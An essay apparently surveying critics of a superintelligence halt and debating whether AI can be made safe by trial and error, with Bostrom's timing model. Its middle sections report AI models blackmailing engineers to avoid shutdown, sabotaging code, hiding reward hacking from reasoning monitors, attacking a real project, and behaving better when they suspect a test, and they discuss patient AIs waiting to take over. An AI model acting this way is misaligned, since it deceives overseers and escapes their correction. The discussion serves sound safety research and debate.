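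Many of the others would have to decide what kind of superintelligence they were being offered. Benanti asks for scientific consensus and public consent, but he also insists that AI must never become humanity's master. An obedient superintelligence might satisfy him, if anything so capable can remain a servant, but it would also do terrible things if its owner told it to. A guardian that follows humanity's considered wishes could refuse that owner, but only because it was no longer just a tool. If either kind could be built, the Rome signatories would have to choose between accepting the danger of misuse and relaxing the rule against a master. They have not yet had to make that choice.

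If a superintelligence were safe, Moore could no longer object that it was unacceptably dangerous, and he would have to explain what else made it immoral. He might say that people do not need it, since narrower tools can cure diseases. But if a safe superintelligence could cure a disease that those tools had failed to cure, he would be asking patients to die for the sake of a limit that many of them did not believe in.

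## Secular critics who reject the transhumanist aim

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies ideas about human extinction, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and gives no religious reason for it. Torres once belonged to the longtermist movement but now attacks it. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Torres agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone. But Torres accused them of objecting only to the timing of superintelligence, which would mean they share the aim of the companies they want to stop.

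### What the title means

Torres thinks most readers will take the book's title literally, although its authors mean that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence "in the near future". As evidence, the review quotes a footnote from a 2024 MIRI report: "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic".

Torres is right about what Yudkowsky and Soares want. Someone who saw only their book's cover would not guess it, but they openly champion human enhancement on the book's website. Torres's paraphrase of the title is slightly wrong. The book's claim covers any superintelligence built with something like current methods and understanding, so it would still apply in 2200 if nobody had solved alignment by then.

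The review's more serious charge concerns the word "extinction". Philosophers distinguish terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Torres believes that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction. Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he did not mind being replaced by a better organism but worried that "the organism won't be better". In another conversation he said that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences who cared about each other and had fun, though he added that nobody faces that choice.

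These remarks show that Yudkowsky does not value the survival of *Homo sapiens* above everything else, but he may still value it, since people can accept a terrible loss in a thought experiment and still think it terrible. Terminal extinction could also happen in two very different ways. In one, an AI kills everyone and its descendants take over the Earth. In the other, people enhance themselves and their children over many generations until no one counts as *Homo sapiens*, without anyone being killed. Torres calls the future Yudkowsky hopes for "digital eugenics", but that label obscures this difference.

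Torres has better evidence that the peaceful version might leave people less free than it suggests. Yudkowsky has publicly wondered whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once "transhuman" ones were possible, and compared it to deliberately having a severely disabled child. He would let existing adults refuse the upgrades. But if most people came to share his doubt, parents who wanted ordinary children would face heavy pressure even if no law forbade it.

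Torres concludes that our species will die out whether or not people can control a superintelligence. This does not follow if people can control it, because its owners could tell it to leave the species alone. In that case, the danger Torres describes comes from the owners.

Torres also argues for a permanent ban on grounds that do not depend on anyone's motives. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares lasting control of a self-improving AI to a perpetual motion machine, because every new version would have to be as safe as the last. Torres complains that Yudkowsky and Soares give no convincing reason to think such control is possible. One reason to think it possible is that a machine with the goal of protecting people would try to give its successors the same goal, just as a misaligned machine would resist correction. That makes lasting safety conceivable, but developers would still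 need a way to make the first version safe.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres developed the wider charge with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on algorithmic bias. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists who follow Ben Goertzel's modern version look forward to people merging with technology, spreading through space and eventually re-engineering space and time. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong that tries to improve human reasoning.

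In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argued that these ideologies form a single bundle because each grew out of earlier ones and they share many adherents. In this view, "doomers" such as Yudkowsky and accelerationists such as Andreessen want the same future and disagree mainly about how likely AI is to kill everyone first. Yudkowsky said much the same in January 2026 about his differences with More, Sandberg and Vita-More.

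Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper in the journal First Monday traces the bundle to eugenics. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they distinguish two waves. In the first, Francis Galton and his followers wanted to change the population over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. The second emerged in the 1990s, after genetic engineering made it possible in theory to alter people within one generation. The biologist Julian Huxley links the two. He published an essay, "Transhumanism", in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

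The critics' historical claim has a real basis. They also make a moral claim, that the old prejudices survive. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, says that racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Torres's examples include a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in the 1990s. Bostrom apologised in 2023, though Torres complains that he did not withdraw the email's claims about race and intelligence. Quotations like this prove that some prominent people have held such views, but they cannot show how common the views are.

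The argument from this history to the present is weaker. Galton also devised the statistical idea of correlation, and Ronald Fisher, another committed eugenicist, developed methods that medical researchers still use in drug trials. Nobody thinks this discredits the trials. Eugenics was wrong because its supporters ranked the worth of human groups and governments sterilised people against their will, so a critic of enhancement has to show that it would repeat those wrongs. Most transhumanists would leave the choice to individuals and parents. Torres replied in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that a liberal programme of eugenics would probably restrict freedom in practice. Torres may be right, but Huxley's career provides little evidence either way for this prediction about enhancement.

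Gebru and Torres also make an argument unrelated to ancestry. In their paper's abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific use but cannot properly test an undefined one for safety. For example, a hospital can check whether a program spots tumours on X-rays, but nobody can write an equivalent list of checks for a machine meant to do anything. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build well-defined systems for particular purposes. Yudkowsky, who also doubts that testing could make superintelligence safe, could accept nearly all of this.

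They do not see him as an ally, because they think talk of existential risk helps AI companies evade responsibility for harm they are already doing to workers, users and the environment. A company that describes itself as protecting humanity while selling an unsafe product deserves that criticism. MIRI sells no such product and wants governments to shut down those companies' main projects.

### Brennan's reply

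In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan grants that the acronym helps explain Silicon Valley to outsiders. A medieval peasant visiting America would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech, and might need the term "liberal democracy" to make sense of their quarrels. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique and that our descendants should spread across the stars.

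But Brennan accuses Torres of treating the premises of a debate as a creed that everyone in it accepts. Some effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Republicans and Democrats share a constitution, but nobody holds either party responsible for laws it voted against. The comparison also suggests that it is unfair to blame people for a worldview's consequences when they are campaigning against them.

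Brennan also criticises Torres's alternative to the transhumanist future. Torres once proposed "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", and elsewhere called for an end to economic growth. Brennan asks what would happen to premature babies and people on ventilators if humanity stopped trying to control nature. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research but condemns Yudkowsky for being willing to enforce a ban with military strikes. Brennan cannot see how anyone would enforce a moratorium without some threat of force.

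These are good objections, though Brennan goes too far in calling Torres's position a complete rejection of technological progress. In the later review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Torres wanted the money going into the race for superintelligence to pay for things such as free health care, which depends heavily on technology. One study projected that this money would total roughly $1.5 trillion in a single year.

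Brennan also describes the dispute inconsistently, first as a factual disagreement about AI and climate change, and then, in the conclusion, as "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. The conclusion is more accurate for Torres and Yudkowsky, who agree that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be deadly. They disagree about whether anyone could ever control one, but Torres would reject Yudkowsky's utopia even if someone could.

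### Values built into the idea of existential risk

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the academic study of existential risk since Bostrom's papers of the early 2000s. This approach combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest possible sum of well-being, and strong longtermism, which gives priority to effects on the distant future.

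Cremer and Kemp show how transhumanist values entered the field's definition of existential risk. Because Bostrom identifies humanity's potential with a very high level of technology, a billion years of sustainable and fair life without major technological progress would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people would agree. Toby Ord leaves the potential undefined and suggests that humanity first make itself safe, then take time to reflect on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that people cannot tell what threatens their potential until they have some idea of what it is.

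Cremer and Kemp argue on moral grounds that a small, unrepresentative group should not define catastrophe for everyone. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association with 760 responses, about 90% of respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that these demographics don't show whether the respondents' values are correct. They infer only that relying on one minority's values is risky when nobody is certain which values are right, a much safer inference than the one from eugenics.

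Their example from AI is less convincing. They point out that Ord's *The Precipice* recommended research into aligned general AI instead of delaying or stopping AI development, and they attribute this to techno-utopian assumptions. But Yudkowsky and Soares are at least as techno-utopian as Ord, and they want a worldwide halt. They differ from people who would press on with alignment research mostly in how hard they think alignment is.

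Cremer and Kemp also suggest that researchers study the risk of extinction separately from the question of which futures are good. This could separate the case for a halt from the hopes of the people making it, since people with very different values can agree that extinction would be bad. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, for example, objects to the suffering and trauma it could cause rather than to the loss of people who might have been born later. Someone who would be content for humanity to farm for a billion years has as much reason as any transhumanist to stop a machine that would kill everyone next decade.

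Even if Torres is right about what Yudkowsky and Soares want, that does not refute their argument about extinction. Their aims do matter when people decide how long a halt to AI development should last, and voters who supported the halt only because they feared extinction would be entitled to a say in that decision.

### Becker and the dream of no limits

Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, opens *More Everything Forever* (2025) with Yudkowsky, whose ambitions include perfect health, immortality and something better than mansions with robot servants for everyone. Becker traces such visions to analytic philosophy and science fiction, according to Farrell's (2025) review for Lawfare, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*. Becker calls the result the "ideology of technological salvation", the belief that once people align AI, technology will take care of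 everything else.

Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed* summarises Becker's verdict on that future as "implausible and morally fraught". The two charges need different evidence. Physics might rule out an endlessly growing civilisation in space, which would make it foolish to plan for one. But an AI would not have to colonise a galaxy to kill everyone on Earth, so Yudkowsky could be right about the danger even if Becker is right about space. An idea's origin in fiction does not make it false either. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel of 1914, and the physicist Leo Szilard had read it before he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

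Becker argues on moral grounds that people see their real political choices only when they accept physical limits, and that dreams of abundance help them avoid hard problems. In Tech Policy Press' *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, he added that people who believe in this vision come to think their own interests match humanity's. This criticism fits an executive who neglects climate change because he expects his company's AI to fix it, but it is harder to apply to people who want that company to stop developing AI.

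Other critics trace Yudkowsky's motives to his fear of death. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, recalls the eulogy Yudkowsky wrote after his brother died at 19, and argues that Yudkowsky's book is really "about and against death". Watkins prefers the philosopher and mystic Simone Weil, who thought people should accept death and empty themselves for others. But Watkins writes that he cannot say whether AI will one day kill us all, and that question matters more than Yudkowsky's grief to a reader deciding whether to support a halt to AI development.

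### Deep atheism and the values of future minds

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes the danger from AI very seriously, offers a more sympathetic criticism in his 2024 essay series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI". *An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith, 2024) continues a discussion of Robin Hanson's complaint that people who fear AI treat it as an alien "other". Carlsmith asks what this fear could lead people to do, even if it is justified.

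Carlsmith calls the attitude behind it "deep atheism". An ordinary atheist may still trust nature, history or progress to turn out well, but a deep atheist does not. Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, defines it as "a fundamental stance of distrust toward the universe" and points out that even a believer can hold it. C. S. Lewis, for example, still believed in God after his wife died of cancer but asked whether God was good. Carlsmith's model of a deep atheist is Yudkowsky, who holds that nobody is ever safe.

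Carlsmith takes this distrust seriously. One of his examples is Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly bears for several summers, loved them and said he would never die by their claws. A bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith observes that someone who tries to be gentle towards an animal, an alien or an AI can be killed by it.

In *When yang goes wrong*, Carlsmith (2024) connects deep atheism with seeking control. If nature cannot be trusted to produce good minds, people have reason to choose the values of the AIs they build. Other people may also have bad values, or good ones that would go wrong if a superintelligence pursued them to extremes. Someone who follows this reasoning to the end will feel safe only if their own values govern everything. Another essay in the series discusses *The Abolition of Man* (1943), in which Lewis warned that one generation might learn to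 shape the minds of all later ones and so rule over people who could never respond.

Yudkowsky saw part of this problem when he proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which looks for wishes that people share. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, objects that the technology industry tends to assume conflicting human interests can be neatly reconciled. Even if they could be, a superintelligence guided by the considered wishes of people alive now would still limit what later minds could become.

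Carlsmith's objection resembles the hubris charge in one way. Solving alignment would not answer it, since only a working alignment method could set the values of every future mind. But Carlsmith is worried about one group's power over others, and is not saying that people must never make a mind greater than their own. A government that used genetic engineering to give every future child the same opinions would overreach in the same way without building any AI. His objection is closer to the liberal case against tyranny than to the story of Babel, and people could answer it by sharing power and leaving later minds free to disagree.

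That restraint is harder to specify. Training shapes an AI's values whether or not anyone intends it, so developers cannot just leave them alone. They could fix as little as possible, for example by ensuring that an AI will not kill people or seize power, and leave the rest open to revision. Carlsmith favours tolerance and respect for boundaries, the norms that allow people with different values to live together. But those norms would protect nobody from an AI that ignored them, so developers would still have to solve part of the alignment problem. People would also have to decide whether to tolerate a future mind that chose to value cruelty.

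Nielsen calls himself an "optimistic cosmist", and his view gives some support to restraint. He agrees that the universe as a whole looks indifferent, but he thinks it allows small creatures to understand their surroundings and build safe places within it, with protections such as courts, armies and immune systems. If such protections can keep minds with different values from destroying one another, nobody has to choose values for all of them. Nielsen admits that the prospect of superintelligence is testing his optimism.

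Treadwell could have stayed out of the bears' territory and avoided the choice between trusting them and caging them. Halting AI development is the equivalent, because nobody needs to trust or dominate minds that do not exist. A halt would still mean controlling the people who want to build those minds, and under Yudkowsky and Soares's plan someone would eventually have to decide what a superintelligence should value.

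## Whether AI can be made safe by trial and error

Optimists who reject the exception mostly expect engineers to make AI safe the way they made aircraft safe. When something goes wrong, investigators find the cause and engineers change the design. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this works for aircraft but think it will fail for superintelligence. This is their main factual disagreement with people such as Barnett and More.

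The Comet, the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers, is a good example of trial and error. In January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. Engineers made dozens of changes to cover every cause they could think of, and the Comets returned to service in March. Sixteen days later another broke up near Naples, killing 21. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate thousands of flights, until the metal split. Fatigue cracks had spread from the corners of openings in the skin. De Havilland, the manufacturer, gave later models a thicker skin and rounder windows, and its competitors also learned from the investigation.

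Before the crashes, De Havilland had tested a section of cabin for thousands of simulated flights. But it had first put that section under unusually high pressure, which happened to make the metal more resistant to fatigue. The company misread a careful test, then guessed wrong after an accident. Engineers eventually got the design right because people were still alive to investigate each failure.

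### The single-try argument

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence's decisive failure would leave nobody to investigate it. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on their book's website, they divide AI development at the point where one or more AI systems could kill everyone if they preferred to. Developers can survive failed tests before that point, but their alignment methods must already work once they pass it. A weaker AI does not see killing everyone as a realistic option, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it had that option.

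They compare this to testing whether a co-worker called Bob would be safe as dictator of the country by making him mock dictator of his town. Bob may behave well because the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up. He would face a very different temptation if he commanded the army.

Developers might try to trick an AI into believing it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI developers can fool is not the one they need to worry about, and that hearing about a weapon is different from having built one. Developers might also try to read the AI's thoughts, but they would then depend on an untested theory of how its mind changes as it becomes more capable or designs its successors.

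In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) accepts that researchers can learn from weaker systems but doubts that they will learn enough. He gives the example of Mars Observer, a NASA probe lost three days before it was due to enter orbit. Its engineers knew the relevant physics and had experience with earlier probes. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up over 11 months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those conditions.

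NASA built an earlier probe, the Viking 1 lander, to accept new software by radio so that engineers could correct mistakes. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so they could never send another.

In the comments on the post, a reader quoted Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had accused Yudkowsky of confusing the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try with the claim that experiments beforehand teach nothing. The 2026 post defends only the first claim. Another reader concluded that the real disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones, and that Yudkowsky's analogies cannot settle it.

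A project with only one try can still succeed. Yudkowsky gives the fall of France in 1940 as an example of having one chance to get defences right, but a reader pointed out that the Germans had only one chance too, and their plan worked. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* similarly complains that the book describes accidents in reactors and spacecraft without mentioning all the reactors and spacecraft that worked. Having a single try makes failure permanent, but to show that failure is likely, Yudkowsky needs his further claim that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its probes.

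### Gradual progress as a reply

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, deny that there is a sharp line between AIs that are helpless and AIs that could conquer the world. They point out that there are many degrees of power in between. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not wipe out humanity. They expect AIs to pass through similar stages, in which the AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people will be able to notice problems and correct them.

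They add that genetic engineering might produce people clever enough to defeat everyone else, yet nobody would say that society has only one try at making genetic engineering safe. This example is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, who hope enhanced humans will solve alignment. A reply to the same example under Yudkowsky's post accepted that enhancement could also go irretrievably wrong, but called the problem significantly easier than the one AI poses.

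Yudkowsky answers gradualism by comparing it to the German invasion of France. The German battalions crossed the border one after another, but France still had no time to rebuild its fortifications. Intermediate stages in AI development help only if they last long enough for people to learn from them and if the problem is visible while it is still small.

A reckless AI that wanted power might try to seize it even with a 1% chance of success, and its developers would probably catch it and retrain it. But an AI that was willing to wait would give them nothing to catch, so after enough retraining, the systems that still behaved well might include patient ones as well as trustworthy ones. Barnett and his co-authors have a strong case if bad motives usually appear early and clumsily, but if such motives usually appear late, a long series of successful corrections could be misleading.

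### Whether the theory can be tested

Barnett and colleagues also argue that current AI systems are evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Between GPT-1 and GPT-5, OpenAI's models became far more controllable because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Millions of people use such systems every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

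They expect this control to continue because of how developers train AI. Yudkowsky and Soares, like Sandberg, compare training to natural selection, which no longer controls what humans want. But natural selection could act only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the standard method of training AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly. Barnett and his co-authors think this is more like human learning. For example, a child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to charge interest will very probably think so too.

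This is a good reason to expect developers to get the behaviour they train for. It is weaker evidence of how an AI would behave in situations its training didn't cover, such as a superintelligence having a real chance to take over.

Barnett and his co-authors' most serious objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is that no observation could count against it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and his co-authors reply that one could say the same of anyone. They argue that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everybody, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

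People trust a co-worker who shares food partly because they know of many others who did the same and meant no harm. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligences. But the charge is still partly fair, because Yudkowsky and Soares count blackmail and cheating by AI models as support for their theory but discount good behaviour. They cannot expect critics to accept such one-sided use of evidence.

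Their critics have a similar problem. If they treat every failure as something for developers to patch, and every patch as proof that patching works, failures cannot count against the optimistic theory either. Both theories predict that today's AIs will mostly behave well and sometimes badly, so most of the evidence so far favours neither.

Barnett and his co-authors also note that blackmail and cheating are human failings, which suggests that the models are not alien. But as a reader of the essay replied on the Effective Altruism Forum, a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be dangerous too.

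### Corrections that worked in 2026

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem in Anthropic's own models mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and had not covered models using software tools on their own.

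To find a remedy, they gave extra training to Claude Sonnet 4, an older model whose initial training ended before anyone published the scenarios. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives amounts of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
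|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with explanations | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging because the model learned from examples of giving advice in conversation, yet its own conduct improved in a quite different setting, with about a twenty-eighth as much text as in the row above. The reasoning in the examples mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, misbehaviour rose to 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about those values and stories of well-behaved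 AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%.

Training directly on situations like those in the tests lowered scores on those tests but not on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. They could tell a superficial fix from a better one, which trial and error requires. However, they showed only that good behaviour can carry over from one situation to another, not that it can carry over from a weak system to one that could overpower its makers.

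Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they were trained on first. Developers can use this to shape a model's values more reliably, but it also means that alignment training alone does not determine those values.

Companies also have to act on the problems they find. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. By contrast, one reader of Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability* post wrote that at least two people had worked out in classified reports how a reactor like Chernobyl's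 could explode, but officials thought the fix was too expensive.

### Corrections that failed or hid the problem

Google found that a correction can hide the problem it is meant to fix. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of "reward hacking", which means taking shortcuts to get a good score without doing the task properly. In one small training run, not part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

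During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its answers increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts taken at the start. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

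As with Viking 1, the attempted repair damaged the means of making further repairs. But Google noticed, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the result to explain why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the training on advice, since a method can work well in one experiment even if most such methods do not. New failures also keep appearing, and *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

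The UK AI Security Institute had a more alarming result in July 2026, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off. The model attacked a real software project, though no harm resulted, according to the institute's October account. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately, it often described such an attack as harmful. This supports Yudkowsky's view that the difficulty lies in an AI's preferences, not its understanding.

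Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, as we would expect if correction were working. But they also said more often that they were in a test. Suppose a model attacks in 20% of cases it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test half the time, researchers will measure a rate of 10%. If its successor behaves the same way but suspects a test 90% of the time, they will measure 2%, even though the successor is just as dangerous in real use. These figures are invented, and the newer models may well have improved, but researchers can't tell that from a lower score alone.

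The 2026 results therefore support using trial and error on systems that people can still switch off. They give much weaker support for using it on a superintelligence, because several of the failures made the tests less reliable.

### Letting accidents serve as warnings

Accidents might also protect people by persuading governments to act. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne argue that preventing small AI accidents could increase the risk of extinction, because people are unlikely to support a ban on advanced AI research until they have seen AI do serious harm. They suggest that it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

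Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, object that this would let people suffer serious harm for a ban that might never come or might not be necessary. They also doubt that it would work. A company can describe a small accident as a glitch it has fixed, and a very large one may come too late. A deceptive AI might cause no accidents, and so give no warning, until it was strong enough to win.

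Sterri and Skjelbred would rely on anger about lost jobs instead. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries, labour movements might demand an international ban, and the two are even willing to consider speeding up automation to bring this about. They think this is less objectionable than allowing accidents, since society already permits firms to replace workers with machines. But they acknowledge that mass unemployment could also strengthen authoritarian movements and increase the risk of war.

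Their plan has much the same moral fault as the one they criticise, because it relies on letting people suffer. It could also leave less time to learn from failures if faster automation brought more investment in powerful AI. The July test suggests a better alternative, since the institute got a serious warning without anyone being harmed. Governments can require more such tests and publish the results, though a test may frighten voters less than a disaster.

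### What would change each side's mind

Supporters of a halt should become more hopeful if researchers learn to predict a new model's motives before training it and those predictions hold through several large increases in capability. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) is an early step towards a theory for making such predictions. It introduces a way to measure which training pressures make traits such as a tendency to misbehave more common.

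They should also be encouraged if one team could hide a harmful aim in a model and another could reliably find it by examining the model's internal workings, even as models grew stronger. Good behaviour would be more reassuring if it continued when a model had strong evidence that nobody was watching.

Optimists should worry if failures corrected in one generation of models return in the next, or if models' behavior keeps improving in tests but not in real use. They should worry even more if someone discovers by chance that a model hid a harmful aim through months of testing. Barnett and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most plausible future risks are those with "direct precedents in existing AI systems", and gave flattery and reward hacking as examples. By that standard, they should now add an attack on a real person's project by a model that could explain why the attack was wrong.

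## What delay costs people alive today

Supporters of a halt want to wait for better evidence that researchers can control a superintelligence. Transhumanists have a particular reason to resent the wait, because they expect superintelligence to end ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, most of them from age-related diseases. If a safe superintelligence could have saved them, people would die because of a halt.

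Under Max More's proactionary principle, people should count the losses caused by delay, and Bostrom (2026) tried to count them in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He judged choices only by their effects on people who exist now (the person-affecting view) and asked when those people should want someone to launch a superintelligence.

### An operation instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity's choice about building superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering surgery. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying on any given day, and over the months those chances add up. Surgery might kill him at once, but if it works he gains many years of better health. Several writers had compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, but Bostrom objects that this assumes a safe alternative. He writes that one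 could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", in answer to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive today can expect about 40 more years, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would still have fatal accidents, but they would live for about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching gives the longer life expectancy when

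(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

m₀ is a person's chance of dying each year before superintelligence, and m₁ is that chance after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. If the yearly chance of death is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that chance, so a life expectancy of 40 years means m₀ is 2.5%. Life without superintelligence is worth q₀/m₀, and launching is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. The condition follows from requiring the second value to exceed the first. If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, the limit would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%.

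The 97% limit depends on the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing. If it only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Even that is more than three times the 10% risk that many supporters of a halt consider outrageous.

### How long to wait

People could also delay the launch until research had made it safer. In Bostrom's timing model, safety work cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while 2.5% of the people still alive die each year. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting for the first year raises the chance of success by a tenth, from 50% to 55%, which outweighs the deaths of 2.5% of those who might have benefited. Once the risk is down to 10%, another year raises the chance of success only from 90% to 91%, a gain of about 1%, which does not outweigh the deaths.

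The best delay, t, comes where the gain and the cost balance:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

In this formula p₀ is the risk at the start, ln is the natural logarithm, and r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, about 0.105 when it falls by 10% a year. If the result is zero or less, people should launch at once. The table gives some results for people who value every future year equally. It corrects a misprint that a reader pointed out in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

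| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk falls by 90% a year, a delay of a year or two is enough. If it hardly falls at all, people will die during the delay and the launch will be little safer. The longest delays make sense when the risk starts very high and falls slowly but steadily.

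Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this model and still support a long halt. With a 99% risk that fell by 1% a year, the best delay would be more than 35 years, and if the risk never fell, it would be best never to launch. Bostrom therefore overstates his case when he writes that an early launch raises life expectancy even on "highly pessimistic" assumptions.

They also don't expect steady progress, because they want smarter humans to take over the work. If the risk stayed at 95% for thirty years and then dropped to 5%, launching now would give people 70 more years on average, by Bostrom's figures. Waiting would give them about 650, even though more than half would die before the launch. If today's risk were 20%, launching now would give them 1,120 years, and waiting the same thirty years would leave them much worse off.

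The results also depend on how much people care about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a remaining life of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The limit in the simple model then falls from 97% to 44%. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years. But discounting can favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better than life now, because waiting postpones the better years.

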